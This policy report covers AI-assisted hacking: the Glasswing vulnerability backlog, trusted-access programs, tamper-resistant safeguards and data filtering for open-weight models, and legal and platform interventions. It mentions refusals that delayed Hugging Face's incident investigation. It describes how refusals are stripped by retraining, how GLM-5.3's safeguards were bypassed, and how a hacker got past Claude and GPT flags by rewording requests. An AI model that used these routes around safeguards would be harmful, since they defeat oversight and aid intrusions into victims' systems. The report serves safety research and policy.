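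Outsiders can measure only this second effort, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a ledger of individual findings. On November 2 the dashboard showed these totals:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

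Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside firm checking them. About 12% of the reported findings had a patch, and according to the dashboard, users may not have installed those patches.

A lower figure has circulated more widely. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 are the part of the 629 patched flaws that the ledger marks as fixed. The ledger reveals findings in stages, which may be why it lags behind the dashboard. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck ended its critique with an advertisement for its own products.

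The trend also depends on the choice of figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 15 new fixes between early September and early November. But the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, as Garrity (2026) recorded at the time in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and by that measure maintainers patched another 208 over the same two months. Openwall (2026) quotes a total of 97 from May 22, so patching has continued at roughly 100 flaws a month.

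That is still far too slow for the number of reports, which more than tripled over the same period, from 1,596 to 5,087. At 100 patches a month, maintainers would need over three and a half years to get through the remaining 4,458 reports. However, many of those are recent, and some are false alarms.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates therefore don't show that other people found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, though VulnCheck also treats them as evidence of this. Garrity's September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for VulnCheck's point. If other people can find these flaws independently, attackers can too.

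### Why the reports pile up

Most of the delay comes from limited human capacity. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The new service lets maintainers, who were already overloaded, request a scan and do some of this checking themselves. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

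Reports need checking because many are less serious than they look. Among the flaws in the September ledger that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, with nine still undecided. Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings are real covers only those that outside firms reviewed, and it includes known flaws and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

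The backlog is therefore less dangerous than its size suggests, but it probably contains hundreds of serious flaws. By about November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched, and Moonshot AI had released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In AISI's tests, Kimi matched Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, at attacking simulated networks. The tests did not measure how well Kimi finds new flaws in source code, so defenders may have more time than the comparison implies.

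Large companies seem to have used their head start better, since they control their own software and can pay people to fix it. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. Neither company has a public ledger like the one for open-source projects, so these claims are harder to check.

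The advantage depends heavily on the defender. Stronger models help a company that can verify a report and update its customers within a week much more than they help a volunteer with 45 new reports or a hospital that installs fixes three months late. Both the volunteer and the hospital also face attackers with better tools than before.

### Trusted access and the argument about power

AI companies' main answer to the defenders' complaints is trusted access. They check who a customer is and what the work involves, then allow security tasks that the model would refuse for other people. OpenAI's program is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In October 2026, Anthropic merged its Cyber Verification Program with Glasswing into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

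AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program after the July break-in. Earlier approval might have prevented the refusals that delayed the investigation, but Hugging Face would have had to apply before it needed help. The evidence would still have left Hugging Face's own systems, because the requests would have gone to an AI company's servers.

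Critics object to limiting access to selected defenders. Hugging Face's co-founder Clement Delangue argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting researcher at King's College London, warned that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, as calling the leading closed labs a duopoly that wants the government "to eliminate their open source competition".

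Philipp Weidmann, who developed the refusal-removal tool that NPR reported on, sees the danger as political. He says unrestricted models that only the powerful can use would "lock in power structures forever". He was working to keep his software available even if hosting sites remove the models people make with it.

Weidmann is right that vetting gives a few companies a great deal of discretion over who counts as a defender. An independent researcher or a critic of a government may find it harder to qualify than a bank. However, trusted access can also benefit people who never get it, because when a vetted company fixes a browser, everyone who uses that browser is safer. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, argued that AI companies should keep their safeguards but change how they allocate access. That change could answer part of Weidmann's complaint if the companies made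 approval quick and open to small organizations.

The word "forever" is harder to justify while open models keep catching up. If open models lag by five months, the companies that Anthropic or OpenAI selects keep their privilege for about five months, and defenders have the same time to fix the flaws a new model finds. A longer lag would make software safer only if defenders used the extra time, and it would also extend the selected companies' advantage.

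## Can a released model be made to keep its safeguards?

A company can choose who uses its closed model, but once it releases a model's weights, the only safeguards that remain are those built into the weights. Refusals are easy to remove because training a model to refuse leaves its underlying knowledge in place. Some researchers are therefore trying to build safeguards that last even when other people can change the weights, a property they call tamper resistance.

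The realistic aim of tamper resistance is to make unwanted behavior difficult to restore, because someone with enough money, data and skill could train an unsafeguarded model of their own. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares this to the ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover a burglar with more time or other tools.

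Researchers usually measure the retraining needed to remove a model's safeguards by the number of tokens of text or the number of steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of text and the training software slightly adjusts the model's weights.

A developer can train a model as usual and then train it further to resist changes, or leave dangerous material out of its training data so that an attacker has little to restore.

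### Training a model to resist alteration

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported the first strong results from training a model to resist alteration. They took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights and suppressed its knowledge of a dangerous subject. Over 750 further rounds of training, they simulated attempts to restore that knowledge and adjusted the weights so that they would fail.

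The team tested the models on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, not the material itself. Each has four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The team then tried to restore the knowledge in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of retraining.

| Subject | Undefended model | Defended model | Defended model after retraining (average) | Loss on a general knowledge test |
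|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological security | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 12.6 points |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 11.7 points |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 7.5 points |

After retraining, the defended model still scored close to chance on computer security questions, while models with earlier safeguards recovered to 41% or 42%. But the defended model lost a lot of general knowledge, which few developers would accept in a model that has to compete with others. The method was also less effective at preserving refusals. After retraining, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against a model trained to keep its refusals, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary one.

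Retesting cast doubt on the claims of durability. Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but a later version of their paper claims hundreds. When Qi and colleagues retested this defense and a similar one, small changes to the test setup made both much less effective, and some results contradicted the original claims. Chance alone could decide whether a defense seemed to work. A model's WMDP score was also sometimes a poor measure of whether it had lost the hazardous knowledge. Qi and colleagues accept that such defenses may still make attacks harder, but they want developers to state exactly which threats they tested.

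*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. Every model, including five with extra defenses, lost its safeguards to at least one kind. An attempt counted as successful only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test, since a broken model that agrees to everything is little use to an attacker. The paper also cites a review of earlier research, which found that inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses withstood several hundred. Inventors probably tend to test against the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defense.

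*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that removing refusals was not consistently harder in the newer ones.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Someone who removes a model's refusals gains little if the model never learned what they want to know. EleutherAI, an AI research group, gives an example in *Deep Ignorance*, its summary of a study it led. A model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses.

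In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. Software searched every document for words on a list. The stricter filter removed any document containing at least two of those words, about 8% of the main training data. A gentler filter had a small AI classifier check some of the flagged documents before deciding whether to remove them. Filtering increased the computation needed for training by less than 1%. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about biological threats.

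The researchers then retrained the models on 24,453 scientific documents about the missing subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added after training.

That is still not much in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-center chips. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost at roughly $200. O'Brien and colleagues expect good retraining data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

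Filtering also has limits that more computing power won't fix. The filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues put it in the prompt. Filtering also seems to work for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as using abusive language or going along with harmful requests. So a developer would still need refusals for everything the filter missed.

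### What researchers added in 2026

Two studies from 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models know too little about weapons to show an effect. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless article could stay in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions.

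However, a model that learned 7,000 times less efficiently is not 7,000 times harder to retrain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured directly how hard retraining is. They removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be retrained on before it predicted medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

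Among models with about 1 billion weights, one with only document filtering needed about 100,000 tokens. One with token filtering needed 230,000, and one that also had the reverse training needed 2.09 million, over 20 times as many as with document filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, which suggests that the technique may work better in large ones.

The absolute cost was still tiny. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on about 20 tokens per weight, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens for the largest. The share of that amount needed to undo the best defense was:

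2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%

This looks much weaker than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' study, but the two tests measured different things. A model can probably learn to predict the next word of a medical article long before it can answer expert questions. The number of tokens a defense withstands is therefore hard to interpret unless we know what the attacker was trying to restore.

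*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's lack of information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, and argues that something else may explain the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured. Its experiments on the same models lasted fewer than 300 steps, so they don't show how the models would compare after 10,000 steps.

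It is also unclear how these results apply to the strongest open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many weights as the largest model in these filtering experiments. OpenAI tried partial filtering on gpt-oss, an open-weight model larger than those in the experiments, which it released in August 2025. It trained gpt-oss on only about half of several biology-related datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction.

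### Why hacking may be different

Removing one subject from a model's training tends to make the model worse at related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the models also became somewhat worse at biology, though much less so than at medicine. The subject closest to hacking is programming, one of the abilities customers value most. Exploiting a program requires understanding how it stores data and checks passwords, and so does writing or repairing it. Anthropic found no significant loss of coding ability when it filtered harmful material from a model's training data, but that experiment concerned weapons such as biological and chemical ones, whereas exploits are themselves computer code.

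The WMDP questions show how hard it is to separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that people who checked 128 of the computer security questions judged 20 of them to test harmless knowledge, such as which command compresses a file. A model that failed all 128 would have lost some basic computing knowledge too.

Deciding which documents to remove is also harder. Researchers often use a standard collection of texts as the material a model should forget. *SHRED* (2026) compared these texts with the correct WMDP answers and found a shared keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer security questions. The comparison is crude because many of the matches were coincidences, but it suggests that a model can learn much of what the security questions test from other sources.

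An agent can also look up what its model never learned. Software companies publish fixes and documentation, and exploit_agent and GLM-5.3 both turned published fixes into exploits. O'Brien and colleagues argue that when a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for biology than for hacking, because a person who finds instructions for growing a virus still has to do the laboratory work, whereas a hacking agent can read about a flaw and then carry out the attack itself.

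Retraining data is also easier to find for hacking than for biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope the expense of retraining will deter attackers, but that expense depends on dangerous biological texts being scarce. Security researchers publish thousands of exploits and explanations of how they work, and although many are worthless, an attacker would need only the good ones.

Few experiments have directly tested whether a released model can keep its safeguards against hacking. The computer security scores of Tamirisa and colleagues come closest, but they are based on multiple-choice questions, and a model could fail those and still break into a network with the right tools. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tries to avoid damaging useful knowledge by leaving dangerous knowledge in the model and training the model to recognize and refuse questions that call for it. The approach also worked in a computer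 security test. However, because the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, the approach's value in an open model depends on whether someone can train the refusal away.

At least one developer has already filtered hacking material from a model's training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer removed collections of exploits, malware code and practical attack instructions. The developer then tested Beam on 50 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. But a score from one finished model isn't enough to determine how much the filtering contributed.

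To find that out, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the hacking material and one without. They would then retrain both, connect them to the same agent framework, and compare how well they attack a simulated network and how well they program. A comment on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the forum page of one of the study's lead authors, describes filtering hacking knowledge without harming ordinary software engineering as a question still to explore.

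Even if filtering worked, it would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to analyze real attack commands and exploit code. A model that had never learned about exploits would have helped them less, and the staff could not have restored that knowledge as quickly as a company can lift a restriction on a hosted model.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer who can't rely on safeguards can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but not build a comparable model from scratch. They made versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused, then trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release these versions.

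The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it access to a web browser and a command line. They tested it on harder, professional-level challenges and on five simulated networks. Its score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and remained below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Removing refusals did not affect these results because the original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks.

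OpenAI classes a model as "High" risk if it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded from the tests that even the altered model did not reach this level in biology or hacking. In biology, gpt-oss might add slightly to what other open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

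OpenAI was judging its own product, but it had better training tools than almost any attacker, so its test was more demanding than most outsiders' tests would have been.

The weak point of the altered gpt-oss was the software around it. The model often misjudged how long a command would take, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches too soon. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of these failures to weak general agent skills rather than gaps in its knowledge of hacking. Agent frameworks are meant to reduce such failures by keeping notes, dividing up the work and retrying failed steps. The researchers acknowledge that they used simple software and that other studies had improved results by having one agent delegate tasks to others.

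The researchers tried some simple ways to improve the model's performance, such as having it choose the best of several actions, but none raised its scores by more than four percentage points. They estimated that it would solve 75% of the professional challenges given 367 attempts at each. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching a downloaded program for flaws, but not for someone trying to stay hidden on a live network.

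The 2025 result therefore applies to gpt-oss with the software OpenAI gave it. Within a year, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, but it is a different and much larger model, so its success doesn't prove that gpt-oss has become more dangerous. Someone would have to test gpt-oss again with newer frameworks to find out. A developer can't take back released weights if a later test gives a worse result, which is a good reason to release a model only if its capabilities fall well short of the danger level.

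The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls worst-case tests of retrained models a necessary step before an open-weight release, and calls for giving testers full access to the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says developers need to assess the harm a model could do after malicious retraining.

Such tests can still mislead if developers compare a new model only with those already available. Wallace and colleagues judged the added risk from gpt-oss to be small partly because other open models were nearly as capable. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

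## Where can companies and governments still intervene?

By withholding a model's weights, a developer prevents all the copies that a release would have allowed. After a release, companies and governments can reach only some of the copies or some of the people using them. Acting then can still matter because many attackers depend on services run by others, such as a site that hosts the model, a cloud company that rents them a server, or a seller who provides both the model and the server.

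### The developer, before release

On August 14, 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, warning that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the delay was needed, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them.

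The delay barely inconvenienced lawful users, but it also seems to have achieved little. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but even excellent refusals would have lasted only until someone removed them. Two weeks also gives defenders little time. On the assumptions used earlier for Project Glasswing, even a program that updates itself may take 51 days from when a flaw is discovered to when a fix is installed.

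A longer delay would give defenders more time and let a developer offer vetted organizations early access. Everyone else would have to wait, including companies that need a capable model they can run privately, as Hugging Face did in July. The developer would also lose customers. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in 2025 that openness was necessary "for people to use our models" (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

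### Hosting sites and their rules

Hugging Face prohibits content designed to gain unauthorized access to computers and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. Whether this policy covers an uncensored model depends on the word "designed". Someone who removes a model's refusals so that it can help write crime novels has not designed it for hacking, even if it will now write malware.

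Hugging Face seems to give weight to how uploaders describe their models, but it has not done so consistently. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October the site removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, which its maker had advertised for offensive hacking. Other models with similar descriptions were still available in November, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

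Hugging Face's procedures are also less strict for hacking than for some other harms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a rule that, before uploading anything, users must take steps to reduce the risk that people could use it to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. The quoted rule does not mention malware. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a project opens a public discussion, which alerts the uploader. If users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers making it less visible. It can also delete content and suspend accounts.

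A hosting site can make a model harder to use without deleting it. In 2022, after someone uploaded a language model trained on posts from the forum 4chan, Hugging Face disabled the features that let visitors try the model in a browser or deploy it with one click, and later blocked access completely.

ConductAtlas recorded no change to the policy's wording between May and October 2026, but the site's ownership is changing. On September 3 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), promised that the site would remain open and continue to support open-weight models from every developer. Nvidia sells the chips that many people use to run these models, so it has little commercial reason to reduce the supply. However, a company of its size may be more sensitive to lawsuits and political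 pressure than Hugging Face was on its own.

GitHub's rule for attack tools is clearer and deliberately permissive. After consulting security researchers for a month, GitHub explicitly allowed dual-use code, which has both lawful and criminal uses, in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). Under its current policy, GitHub assumes that people who publish such code mean well, but it prohibits using the site to carry out an attack, for example by delivering malware to victims.

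When abuse of a dual-use project becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict access to it, usually by requiring visitors to log in, but only if this helps disrupt an ongoing attack that uses GitHub to distribute the code. GitHub keeps the restriction temporary where possible and does not aim to remove every copy. The policy would therefore have done little about the thousands of ARTEX forks, even if GitHub had acted before the developer withdrew the original. A stricter rule would hinder the testers who use these tools to find weaknesses before criminals do.

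Ollama also runs a registry, a catalog of models that its program can install directly, including uncensored ones. Ollama's choices about what to list may matter more than the registry's size suggests. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications built on uncensored models mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models powered 499 of the 1,643 applications, mainly because Ollama offered it by default. If Ollama stopped listing uncensored models, beginners would find them harder to install, but anyone who already had a model could still run it.

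### Three accounts and many possible replacements

Three accounts made about half of the repackaged copies on Hugging Face, so acting against these accounts seems to be an efficient way to reduce the supply. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the people who remove refusals also repackage models, so most depend on someone else to make their work convenient to run. One of the three accounts takes requests from the public and has roughly 3,000 discussions.

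Banning an account could remove a lot of harmless material. One account has published more than 26,000 models, of which 10a Labs counted 364 as uncensored copies. Banning it would remove about 70 other models for each uncensored one. Hugging Face could instead delete only the 364, or ask the people who run automated repackaging services to skip models labeled as uncensored. Skipping labeled models would give uploaders a reason to stop using the label.

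Users may also move models to another site. In 2025, payment processors pressured Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, and it announced a ban on models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organized an archive and uploaded the models to Hugging Face. These models had nothing to do with hacking, but the episode suggests that announcing a removal in advance can give users time to save the models and upload them elsewhere.

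Large language models would be more expensive to host elsewhere if a site removed them. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, so even a 4-bit copy takes at least 160 GB, about 40 times as much as a typical small model. Few sites will store and distribute thousands of files that size for free. Hosting sites therefore probably have the most influence over the largest open models, which are also the most useful for hacking.

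Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering models without safeguards to everyone is different. That is a reasonable argument for removing models advertised for attacks. Removing them would deter some casual users without affecting people who want an uncensored model for fiction.

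### Sellers of access

An AI company can close the account behind a dark LLM service, as Google did with Xanthorox, and it can also sue. In December 2024, in a federal court in Virginia, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft alleged that they had collected its customers' exposed API keys, used them to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers, bypassed the safeguards and resold the access. The case did not concern hacking with AI, since the buyers mostly made abusive images, including sexual images of celebrities, but stolen access is resold to hackers in the same way.

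The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. According to Microsoft, members then blamed one another, and some posted personal information about the company's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

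Microsoft used a civil case to take control of the website without waiting for an arrest in any of those countries. But Microsoft could point to victims, server logs and a contract that the defendants had broken. Z.ai could hardly bring the same case against someone who sells an uncensored GLM-5.3, because the model's MIT license allows such sales.

Services can also return after a takedown. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) gives examples from Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against malware services. The malware Bumblebee reappeared within five months of its disruption in 2024, and SystemBC reappeared within three. Police have sometimes disrupted the same service twice. But the security company Proofpoint found that the disruptions had lasting effects, because criminals had to rebuild their methods and became more suspicious of one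 another. The market for dark LLM services already has so much fraud that further distrust could seriously damage it.

### Payments and rented computers

The Civitai case shows how much influence payment processors have over a business that takes card payments. Criminal sellers usually take cryptocurrency, so the same pressure would fall mainly on legal companies that offer uncensored models and on their lawful customers.

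Cloud companies have more influence over the use of the strongest open models, because most attackers could run these models privately only on a rented or hijacked server. Cloud companies can check customers' identities and switch off a server after a complaint. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers.

A company that rents out a bare server normally doesn't know which model the customer is running. It could find out by inspecting the customer's files, but many lawful customers run their own models to keep their data confidential. Checking customers' identities won't stop an attacker who has broken into someone else's cloud account, as Google suspects UNC6508 did.

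Companies that host open-weight models for others receive the prompts, so they can look for patterns of abuse much as Anthropic or OpenAI does, but only if they choose to keep the records. Governments could require large hosts to investigate abuse reports and know who their biggest customers are. Small customers would lose little privacy if the identification rule applied only to heavy use.

Organizations that attackers target can take precautions no matter which model the attacker uses. They can install fixes sooner, check that users are allowed to see the records they request, and remove permissions that outside applications no longer need. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. But the targeted organizations have to pay for them, and a small hospital may lack both the money and the staff.

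| Where to act | Possible action | What it reaches | What it misses | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Delay or withhold the weights | Every use of the new model | Earlier models and other developers' models | They wait, or lose a model they could run privately |
| Hosting site | Remove or hide altered models and attack frameworks | Uncensored models and agent frameworks | Saved copies and other sites | Researchers and testers may lose useful material |
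| Application registry | Stop listing uncensored models | Beginners who run models at home | Files from elsewhere | Installing a model takes more work |
| Seller of access | Close accounts, sue, seize websites or prosecute | Dark LLM services and stolen access | Sellers out of reach and new brands | Small if the seller is clearly criminal |
| Payment firm | Refuse to process payments | Services that take cards | Cryptocurrency and free services | Legal companies may lose their business |
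| Cloud company or model host | Check identities, investigate abuse, cut off access | Large models on rented servers and hosted open models | Home computers and hijacked servers | Less privacy |
| Potential victim | Fix flaws and limit permissions | Attacks through every channel | Organizations without money or staff | The expense of better security |

### When is it a crime to supply a hacking tool?

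Breaking into a computer is illegal in most countries, whatever software the intruder uses. Many countries also punish people who make or supply hacking tools. The main international agreement on these crimes is the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, often called the Budapest Convention.

Article 6 requires countries to outlaw making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for crimes such as illegal access or interfering with data. A person commits the offense only if they act intentionally and without right, and intend the program to be used for such a crime. The article also covers passwords, access codes and similar data. It excludes tools made or shared for authorized testing or to protect a computer system.

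Countries may opt out of much of Article 6, but not the part about selling or distributing access codes. A seller of stolen API keys is therefore in a weaker legal position than someone who publishes an attack framework. A stolen key also has no comparable lawful use. China and Russia have not joined the convention.

The United Kingdom applies these ideas through section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990. It is an offense to make or supply an "article", which includes a program or data, intending that someone use it for a computer crime. Supplying an article is also an offense if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it that way, so prosecutors don't always have to prove that the supplier wanted the crime to happen. It is also an offense to obtain an article to use in such a crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

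The word "likely" concerns security researchers because anyone who publishes a popular testing tool can guess that some criminals will download it. British guidance reduces the risk of prosecution by directing prosecutors to consider whether the person developed the tool mainly for crime, whether it is widely available through legitimate channels, and whether it has widespread lawful use.

These tests would make it hard to prosecute the developer of ARTEX, which won a public contest for security testers. Someone who publishes a tool for removing refusals would be even harder to prosecute, because the tool itself doesn't break into computers and many people use the resulting models for role-play. A seller who goes on a criminal forum and recommends a chatbot for phishing would be much easier to convict.

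Evidence of intent often comes from how a seller deals with customers. Colton Grubbs sold a remote-control program called LuminosityLink for $39.99 to more than 6,000 people and at first described it as a tool for system administrators. According to the US Department of Justice, he later admitted knowing that some customers used it to control victims' computers without permission. A court sentenced him to 30 months in prison in 2018. Describing Xanthorox as a tool for ethical hacking would not protect its developer against similar evidence.

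There seems to be no public record of a conviction for selling a dark LLM service. Sellers hide their identities and may live in countries that won't extradite them. Customers who pay for a malware generator and never receive it are also unlikely to report the fraud, since they would have to tell the police what they tried to buy.

AI companies have to judge intent with much less evidence than a court. Uren describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while claiming to be doing authorized testing. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The hacker could continue by rewording those requests. The researchers who examined his working folder had much more evidence, including his résumé with his full name.

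### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act places the heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act exempts many open-weight models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. It also applies to foreign developers who make a model available in the EU, and De Gregorio points out that this includes publishing it on Hugging Face.

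The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate of the number is:

6 × weights used for each token × training tokens

Kimi K2, the earlier Moonshot model behind KawaiiGPT, has about 1 trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot AI reported training it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

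Kimi K2 was trained with less than a third of the threshold's compute, although it was among the strongest open models when it came out in 2025. De Gregorio warned that a compute threshold could miss efficient but dangerous models and recommended also considering tested capabilities. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on that basis, but someone first has to notice that the model is dangerous.

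The EU AI Act applies more readily to a model's original developer than to people who modify the model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall could work for a closed model. If the model is open-weight, a recall would stop the developer from distributing it and perhaps persuade European websites to delete their copies, but it would not remove copies that people had already saved.

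### The United States, Britain and China

US federal policy relies mainly on voluntary testing. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release, along with a classified process for measuring how well the models hack. Foreign developers do not have to take part. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, about three weeks after the weights became public.

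The government has also threatened Chinese developers, but largely over intellectual property. In July, the White House accused Moonshot AI of training its models on the outputs of American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible. The government could also add companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. An export restriction could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips for its next model, but would not prevent anyone from downloading the current one.

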